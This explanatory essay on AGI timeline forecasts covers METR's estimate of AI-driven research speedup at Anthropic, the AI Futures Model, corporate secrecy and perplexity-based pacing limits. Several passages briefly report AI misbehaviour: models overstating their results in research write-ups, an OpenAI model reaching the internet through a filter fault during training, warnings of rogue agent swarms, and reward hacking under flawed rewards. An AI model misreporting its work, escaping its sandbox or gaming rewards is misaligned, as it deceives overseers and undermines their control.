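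METR's findings, published on November 5, relied heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

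The estimate depends on which models METR includes and how it analyzes them. Bot Mutiny gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Adding unreleased models increased the estimated acceleration. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given a speedup of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because METR had newer data.

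The shape of the curve is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), a reader of METR's report, redrew its graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Both curves fit the past year about equally well, but a one-time jump would not happen again next year. METR adds that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up.

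METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration today, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The 80% is a judgment based on interviews and internal data. Measuring it directly would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company whose researchers worked without AI.

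Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using its best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

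An uplift of 12 for individuals could be consistent with a doubling of the company's rate of progress, for example if AI made 55% of the work behind each new model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. But a survey at another company implies a much smaller effect. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% could do the whole team's work with AI, each person's uplift would be about 1.7. With an uplift of 12, a team could lose more than 90% of its members and still get the same amount done. The comparison is rough, since the two companies use different models and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, but it is hard to explain a sevenfold gap by these factors.

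### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and, according to the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version includes METR's conclusion that it saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but not the analysis behind it. METR was not confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

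ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said that publishing what drives the speedup would show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

METR took no payment from Anthropic other than free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and that METR could lose access in future if it criticized the redactions. Outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust, though none of this makes it wrong.

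Outsiders had less information before the study. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

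A speedup of 1.97 is indeed less than 2, but a reader of the public version could reasonably have assumed 1.3. Many outside experts expected a similarly small speedup. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Anthropic's internal analysts were closer to METR's eventual estimate than any of them, so insiders seem to have an advantage when they measure their models' progress. The 12-fold answers from the same company suggest that this advantage comes from the measurements rather than from working there.

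### Research without human help

METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. AI's results at doing the research alone have been poor so far.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method's improvement, even though they already knew about the method.

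In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Epoch AI's test uses a high standard, because it compares a model's attempt with a human idea that worked well enough to publish. Most human attempts to invent a training method fail, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved little. The test would be easier to interpret if Epoch AI had given people the same assignment.

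These results don't contradict METR's estimate, since AI can double a company's pace by writing code and running experiments while people choose what to try, but they do matter for how far the speedup can go. If choosing ideas and judging results make up a fifth of the work and AI can't help with them, research can go at most five times as fast, even if everything else takes no time. Forecasts of explosive progress require AI to take over that part as well. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

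### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project has built a forecasting model around the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research. In it, an AI system's ability depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. More capable AI automates more of the coding and gets better at choosing which experiments to run (research taste). This speeds up research, so training methods improve sooner and effective compute grows faster. The project runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and uses the spread of results to give a probability for each date.

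The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The authors first used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would need. But nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, so in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. They prefer the programmer method, which also has a simple version that takes one line:

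months to wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the formula subtracts 1 from the uplift to get the gain, and assumes that the gain grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, estimated that programmers' current uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

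Other plausible inputs give different dates:

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Months to an uplift of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 (new programmers in METR's second trial) | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 (returning programmers in that trial) | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026) | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
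| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

Going from the lowest current uplift in the table to the highest moves the date by only about two and a half years. The date depends more on the assumption that the uplift keeps doubling at a steady rate, and the evidence for that assumption is weak.

That evidence comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 4 in seven months. The gain over working without AI therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The forecasters accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the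 exaggeration had grown.

That is true if employees always overstate the gain by the same proportion, but not if they overstate their speed by the same proportion. In METR's first trial, the programmers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated to the same degree, their answers of 1.25 and 4 would correspond to real uplifts of 0.84 and 2.7. AI would still have become much more useful in those seven months, but the formula could not give a doubling time because AI would have slowed the staff down at first, leaving no initial gain to double.

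Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on any single measurement, though they chose the uncertain inputs for all three methods.

### From 2030 to 2027 in three months

On November 10, five days after METR published its study, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. They estimated that overall AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

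Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because computing power and other constraints limit how much extra labor helps. The authors calculated that AI's contribution was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had estimated that events were moving more slowly than in the scenario.

To get a new date, they kept only the runs of the model that produced a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, three months later. When they also required the speedup in May 2026 to be 1.2, the date moved later, because AI's influence was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept. They also extended several trends by hand. Extrapolating AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how many research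 tasks it has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028.

Most of these dates fall within about a year of one another, but they aren't independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company over much the same period. The last date is also based on the kind of self-report that METR trusts least.

The revision also depends on 1.7 being roughly correct. If the acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, 1.3, and AI causes 80% of it, AI makes progress only 1.24 times as fast. That is within the range Greenblatt expected before the study, so it would not justify a large revision. The 4% figure from the authors' old model is some evidence that the measurement is too high. They concluded instead that the model was wrong, but after exploring several explanations they could not say with confidence why.

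Their forecasts since *AI 2027* have moved in both directions:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for the scenario's main milestones, and the authors' medians are somewhat later |
| February 2026 | The period from automated coding to superintelligence runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Median dates for an Automated Coder are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
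| November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher probably arrives in 2027, with a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 |

The rows give dates for different milestones, so comparing the dates alone understates the latest change. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder because it has to replace researchers as well as programmers. In under three months, Lifland went from expecting an Automated Coder in 2030 to expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

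Good forecasters revise their forecasts as news arrives, but their forecasts should not swing widely too often. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the squares of all later changes in that probability should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the outcome is known.

Lifland's August figures suggest that he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher perhaps a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The expected total of the squared changes in his forecast is then 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13. If he now gives it 55%, that one change contributes 0.40², or 0.16, which is more than the total expected over the forecast's whole life. This doesn't prove that he judged badly, because the rule describes an average, and if an event with a 15% chance happens, the forecast has to rise to 100%. Repeated large swings in both directions would be a clearer sign of overreaction,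 but the record is too short to show them.

The model's authors updated quickly, published their reasoning and admitted the miss, which few forecasters of AGI do. But the model gave less than a 4% chance to something they believe happened within three months. If a competing model had given it a 20% chance, the odds favoring that model over theirs would have risen more than fivefold. A model that misses by that much over three months is not good evidence for dates several years away, and the new 2027 forecast relies on filtered runs of the same model, short trends and the authors' judgment.

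The simple version can be checked before 2028. If programmers' uplift was 2 in August 2026 and the gain above 1 doubles every five months, uplift should reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. METR could test those numbers with another randomized trial, if it can find enough programmers willing to work without AI.

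## How competition affects judgements of closeness

Competition can distort judgments of how close AGI is because some forecasts are more profitable than others, and because rivals hide their data and misjudge one another. Much of the evidence for the 2027 forecasts, for example, comes from Anthropic, which sells the technology being forecast and decides what outsiders may see. Forecasts can also speed up or slow down the work they describe.

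### Who gains from early and late dates

Frontier companies have to commit to paying for computing power years before they earn the money back. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) adds up four of OpenAI's computing contracts to about $710 billion, payable over several years. That is 14 times the roughly $50 billion a year the company was earning in late November. The contracts make sense only if OpenAI's products soon become worth far more, so the company needs investors who believe they will.

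Anthropic went public in November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives an expected valuation of more than $1 trillion. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan in the prospectus is to have AI help build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. A company could hardly sell shares on that basis if it thought this was decades away.

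Predicting that AGI is close also helps companies hire. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese companies struggle to attract researchers who work in the United States, partly because those researchers want to see progress at the frontier firsthand. A company that says it is close to AGI is offering recruits the chance to see that progress.

Predictions that AGI is near make a company's policy advice seem urgent. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would favor the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere. But sincere warnings can still serve a company's interests. When Amodei called for slower progress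 in September 2026, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race. A slowdown that held every company in place would have preserved its lead.

Other groups have reasons to predict that AGI is far away. Officials and companies that oppose new rules have an easier case if AI improves gradually. Critics who have said for years that the industry exaggerates would be embarrassed if AGI came soon. Even a company that benefits from excitement may sound cautious in a legal document, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Zvi notes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make the company sound normal.

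None of this shows that any particular forecast is wrong. Insiders see unreleased models, so when progress is faster than it looks from outside, honest insiders will give earlier dates than honest outsiders. To tell bias from better information, a forecaster can look at cases where they would lead to different results.

If insiders are biased toward early dates, their wrong predictions should mostly be too early. Company leaders' short-range promises have mostly erred in that direction, though often by only months. If insiders are better informed, independent people who see the same data should come to agree with them. This happened with METR's staff, who had not expected much acceleration until they examined Anthropic's internal data.

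Another test is whether people keep their views after they lose the financial incentive to hold them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was willing to give up his shares to be free to criticize the company, yet his forecasts are still among the earliest. Money can't easily explain that, although he may have kept beliefs he formed among colleagues who expected rapid progress.

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report described the company's research speedup more vaguely and less dramatically than the private version did. If the public account was misleading, the aim was not to create excitement.

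These tests suggest that insiders know more than outsiders about how fast their models are improving now, and that company leaders promise products somewhat sooner than they deliver them. Nobody has been able to run these tests on predictions of when AGI will arrive, because nobody outside the companies has examined their internal evidence about that date and published a comparison.

### Data that rivals keep from one another

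Outsiders could correct for insiders' bias more easily if they had the same data, but companies withhold much of it to keep it from rivals. As a result, the people who know most about how close AGI is are often those with the most to gain from what others believe about it.

Until November 22, 2026, for example, outsiders did not know how training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had changed across OpenAI's models. The company's chief scientist then published the figures, and Zvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4 by this measure after almost three years. Nearly all the progress between them had come from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. In 2026 the loss began to fall quickly again. A forecaster who knew this in the spring would have had good reason to expect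 faster progress, because a source of improvement that had nearly stopped was contributing again.

Companies also keep secret how much computing power they use for training. On December 4, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and said that outsiders had generally assumed more. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, adds that he attributes much of the recent progress to better methods.

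Overestimating the computing power behind a model can distort a forecast, because the forecaster will give hardware too much credit for the model's abilities and better methods too little. The forecaster may then expect progress to slow when companies run short of chips or money, even if improvements in methods would keep it going.

The most direct secret AI companies keep is their next model. Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the November model as a significant jump over Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anyone who judged the frontier by the models on sale that month was therefore relying on older technology.

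There are no shared figures on how far AI has automated AI research, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a collective action problem. Everyone might be better off if all the companies published them, but the first to do so may help its rivals and attract regulators. Anthropic redacted METR's study partly for the same commercial reason.

AI companies' secrecy is partly a choice. Anthropic published its loss curve on December 4, after OpenAI had published its own loss figures. Zvi had thought securities law might keep Anthropic from doing so until December 14, when the quiet period after its share sale was due to end.

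### Three mistaken estimates of rivals

Secrecy also makes rivals misjudge each other. Governments have had this problem for much longer than AI companies, and historians can now compare some governments' estimates of their rivals with what those rivals were doing.

| Weapon | Estimate at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Possibly a large number of bombs by the end of 1943 (physicists at Los Alamos, August 1943) | Germany surrendered in May 1945 without even a working reactor |
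| First Soviet atomic bomb | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 (CIA, July 1949) | The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 in 1961 or 1962 (US intelligence, August 1958) | About four launchers in September 1961 |

Physicists who had fled Europe knew that German science was strong and that a German laboratory had discovered nuclear fission. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, two of the leading physicists on the American project, gave the warning in the table. But the German army had given up in early 1942 on getting a bomb in time for the war, and the remaining research was small. British intelligence concluded by January 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. The Americans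 weren't sure until they captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg that November.

The fear was reasonable, because underestimating the threat could have lost the war. But planners who prepare for the worst plausible case can easily start to treat it as the likely one.

American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. They thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and they did not know how much its spies had learned about the American design. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had made a better forecast in 1944, when they wrote that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty. All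 three men knew the American program extremely well.

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. US intelligence estimated how many long-range missiles Soviet factories could build, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about mass production. But the first Soviet missile was clumsy and expensive, and the Soviets built few launchers for it. Satellite photographs helped bring the American estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers by September 1961. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, had usually given higher figures than the Army and Navy.

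Rivalry produced one estimate that was much too late and two that made the rival seem far too advanced, so a forecaster can't correct for it by always moving a date in the same direction. It matters more why an estimate was wrong, for example because people planned for the worst case or confused what a rival could build with what it had built.

### Rival companies and China

AI companies can learn much more about one another than the wartime powers could. They can buy access to a rival's released model and test it the same day, and researchers often move between companies. Companies' mistakes about rivals' released models are therefore likely to be small. Unreleased models and new training methods are harder to judge, and satellite images can't reveal algorithms.

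The historical comparison is also limited because by 1945 everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and analysts only had to estimate how long the Soviet Union would take to build one. Nobody knows what AGI requires, so an AI company could know exactly how far ahead of its rivals it is without knowing how close any company is to AGI.

The missile gap is most relevant to American views of China. Qian points out that Chinese models have consistently scored months behind American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. She thinks they often mistake a Chinese plan for an achievement, or a resource for a capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that doesn't help much without enough advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in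 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although some feared that Chinese researchers were going home in large numbers.

Qian's comparison of public models is much stronger evidence than Khrushchev's boasts were, because anyone can download many Chinese models for free and test them. The comparison still can't rule out a secret model or a sudden improvement in methods. She mainly argues that policymakers have never said how large a lead would be enough, so no measurement could reassure them.

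Estimates of the American lead over China can affect when AGI arrives because they limit how much American companies are willing to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that began the September debate, argues that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. If the United States underestimates that lead, it may race when it could wait, and AGI may arrive earlier. If it overestimates the lead, it may slow down more than its actual lead allows.

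### Forecasts that speed up or delay AGI

A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives. Suppose AGI would otherwise take 40 months, but a popular forecast attracts enough money to make progress 25% faster. AGI then arrives in 32 months. Someone who had forecast 32 months would look like a better forecaster than someone who had said 40, even though the second person was right about what would have happened without the popular forecast.

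The atomic bomb is an extreme case. Scientists' mistaken fear that Germany was ahead in developing one helped persuade the United States to spend about $2 billion on its own bomb, which it built within a few years.

It is harder to say how much belief in AGI drives investment in AI. Zvi reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, but the company also had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which would attract investors even if none of them expected AGI. Markets also react to ordinary business news. On December 4, hours after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which sell computing power to OpenAI, fell by 9.4% and 12%. AGI forecasts probably affect investment, but these figures don't distinguish their effect from that of sales.

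A forecast can also delay what it predicts by frightening people into slowing down. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He wrote this to persuade companies and governments to prevent it. If they do, that won't show that the warning was wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already delayed some of their work. Infobae reports that a fault in network filters let an OpenAI model get onto the internet during training on September 20, and that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, resuming 11 days later. Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although it had no such incident. These delays are short compared with the uncertainty in any AGI forecast, but a rule requiring such delays for every new model would have a larger effect.

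Amodei proposed such a rule on November 30. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successor. If AGI were five model generations away, and each wait stopped all progress, the rule would delay AGI by 10 to 15 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

### What the racing model assumes and finds

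*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a mathematical model to examine how rivals' knowledge of one another affects the danger of a race. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability, *c*, and chooses how much safety work to do, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

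A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and if *e* is 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader chooses *s*, the trailing team can get just under *s* − Δ by overtaking, or *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. It prefers to overtake whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can afford a safety level of only

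*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is halved, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. A larger lead also makes the race safer, because the leader has less to fear from being careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising result is about how what the teams know affects the risk of disaster. The table gives the average risk for two teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 1.5.

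| What each team knows | Risk with full enmity (*e* = 1) | Risk with half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 52% | 30% |

In the model, teams are most careful when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would change who wins. Most of the danger appears once each team learns its own capability. If teams also learn their rival's capability, the risk rises slightly when enmity is high and falls slightly when enmity is moderate. The model is therefore a weak argument against companies publishing how advanced they are, since each company already knows its own position and can test its rivals' products.

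The percentages depend on the model's simple assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. In the model, one winner takes everything, each team chooses its safety level only once, and more safety always means less speed. In reality, some safety work may make a product more useful, which would reduce the conflict between safety and speed. The assumption that caution puts a team at a disadvantage fits OpenAI's experience. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

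The biggest omission for the events of 2026 is the possibility of an agreement between the teams. Companies that published their internal figures that fall hoped to make such an agreement possible.

### From a call for a slowdown to a proposed limit

Amodei's essay, published on September 12, 2026, asked for independent evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually international coordination. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google's Demis Hassabis quickly expressed support. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

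Amodei had written that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to compete less, whatever their reasons. On September 18, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to a slowdown that would keep their products from improving. Four days later, OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models. They were clearly still competing on price, but that doesn't show whether they had agreed on anything else.

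Companies have a strong reason to prefer a joint slowdown, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and falls behind the others. Zvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will go no further unless the whole industry does.

To slow down together, companies need a way to tell when they have reached the agreed point. "Stop before AGI" would not work, since they don't agree on what AGI is or how close it is. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, recorded after Amodei's essay, that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI suggested a measure two months later.

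### Perplexity as a measure of closeness

On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers track perplexity. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text in the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The model reads a text it has not trained on, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its log-perplexity is

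−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Perplexity itself is *e*, the base of natural logarithms, raised to this power. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain of the right token would have a log-perplexity of 0. This is the same kind of loss that scaling laws predict.

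Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports what OpenAI's models could do at various scores. The middle column converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Abilities OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
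| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

Pachocki expects more major new abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%. He says OpenAI does not know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

Perplexity is difficult to use for predicting AGI because nobody knows which score corresponds to it. The score measures a company's progress, and scaling laws can help predict the next one, but even the abilities in the table were matched to scores only after the models existed. Pachocki also acknowledges that the lowest possible score is unknown, because some text is inherently unpredictable. He expects small improvements near that lowest score to bring larger gains in ability, so a company could seem to be slowing down when its models were improving fastest.

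Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had made specific progress in monitoring their models, such as finding a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman included this idea in a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit as safety methods and people's abilities improve.

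Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal names no initial limit, no one to verify it and no penalty for breaking it. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's scores, because the company measures them on its own private code. Amodei's plan, published hours earlier, gives the government a larger role by letting public agencies or licensed testers block a company from training or releasing a model.

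### Kaplan's objections and the pressure on any measure

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* report these figures, which use Anthropic's version of the ECI:

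| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, about a year and a half of progress at the public index's recent pace, while the loss hardly changed. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

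Pachocki had already listed this weakness and proposed using perplexity together with other measurements. Kaplan's figures are therefore a decisive objection to a limit based on perplexity alone, but not to OpenAI's whole proposal.

His other main objection is that companies could easily game the measure. Companies try to make their models look better than they are on leaderboards, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look worse. One way is to change how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a document is 1,000. If the software splits the document into 1,250 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.8, but if it uses 1,000 longer tokens, the average is 1.0. The model would seem to be back at GPT-3.5's level without predicting the document any worse. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes would prevent this particular trick, and Microsoft's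 AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested doing so.

Because the limit would not measure reinforcement learning, it could also encourage a company to rely more on that method and keep its first stage of training small. Kaplan worries that this would make models less safe, because flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score in ways its developers never intended.

Kaplan would combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to game several measures at once, but each has its own problems. METR, for example, thought the speedup at Anthropic could plausibly be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If an agreement set its limit at 2, a company that wanted to continue could argue for the lower figure while its rivals argued for the higher one.

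The two companies also have an interest in which measure is chosen. OpenAI proposed one that it had tracked for years on its own code, and Anthropic prefers a wider set that includes an index it already calculates internally. Both have given good technical reasons, and nothing published so far shows that either choice would favor the company that made it. But outsiders can't check this, because the companies measure loss on different data, so their scores aren't comparable. One exception is Microsoft, which tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

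Kaplan proposes to prevent gaming by putting independent auditors inside the companies, where they can examine models that outsiders can't use. Auditors could confirm that a company was below a limit without telling its rivals how far below. That would protect trade secrets and might make an agreement easier to reach, but outside forecasters would learn little more than that no company had crossed the limit yet.

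## Fields whose forecasts are scored often: weather, world politics and technology costs

Nobody knows how far ahead AI forecasts stay useful, because few of them have reached their target dates. People who forecast weather, world politics or technology costs have scored thousands of predictions, so they know roughly how fast their accuracy falls as they look further ahead.

### Weather and the Brier score

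The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for forecasts such as "a 30% chance of rain". For *N* forecasts, it is the average of the squared errors:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × [(*f*₁ − *x*₁)² + (*f*₂ − *x*₂)² + … + (*f*ₙ − *x*ₙ)²]

where each *f* is a stated probability and each *x* is the outcome (1 or 0).

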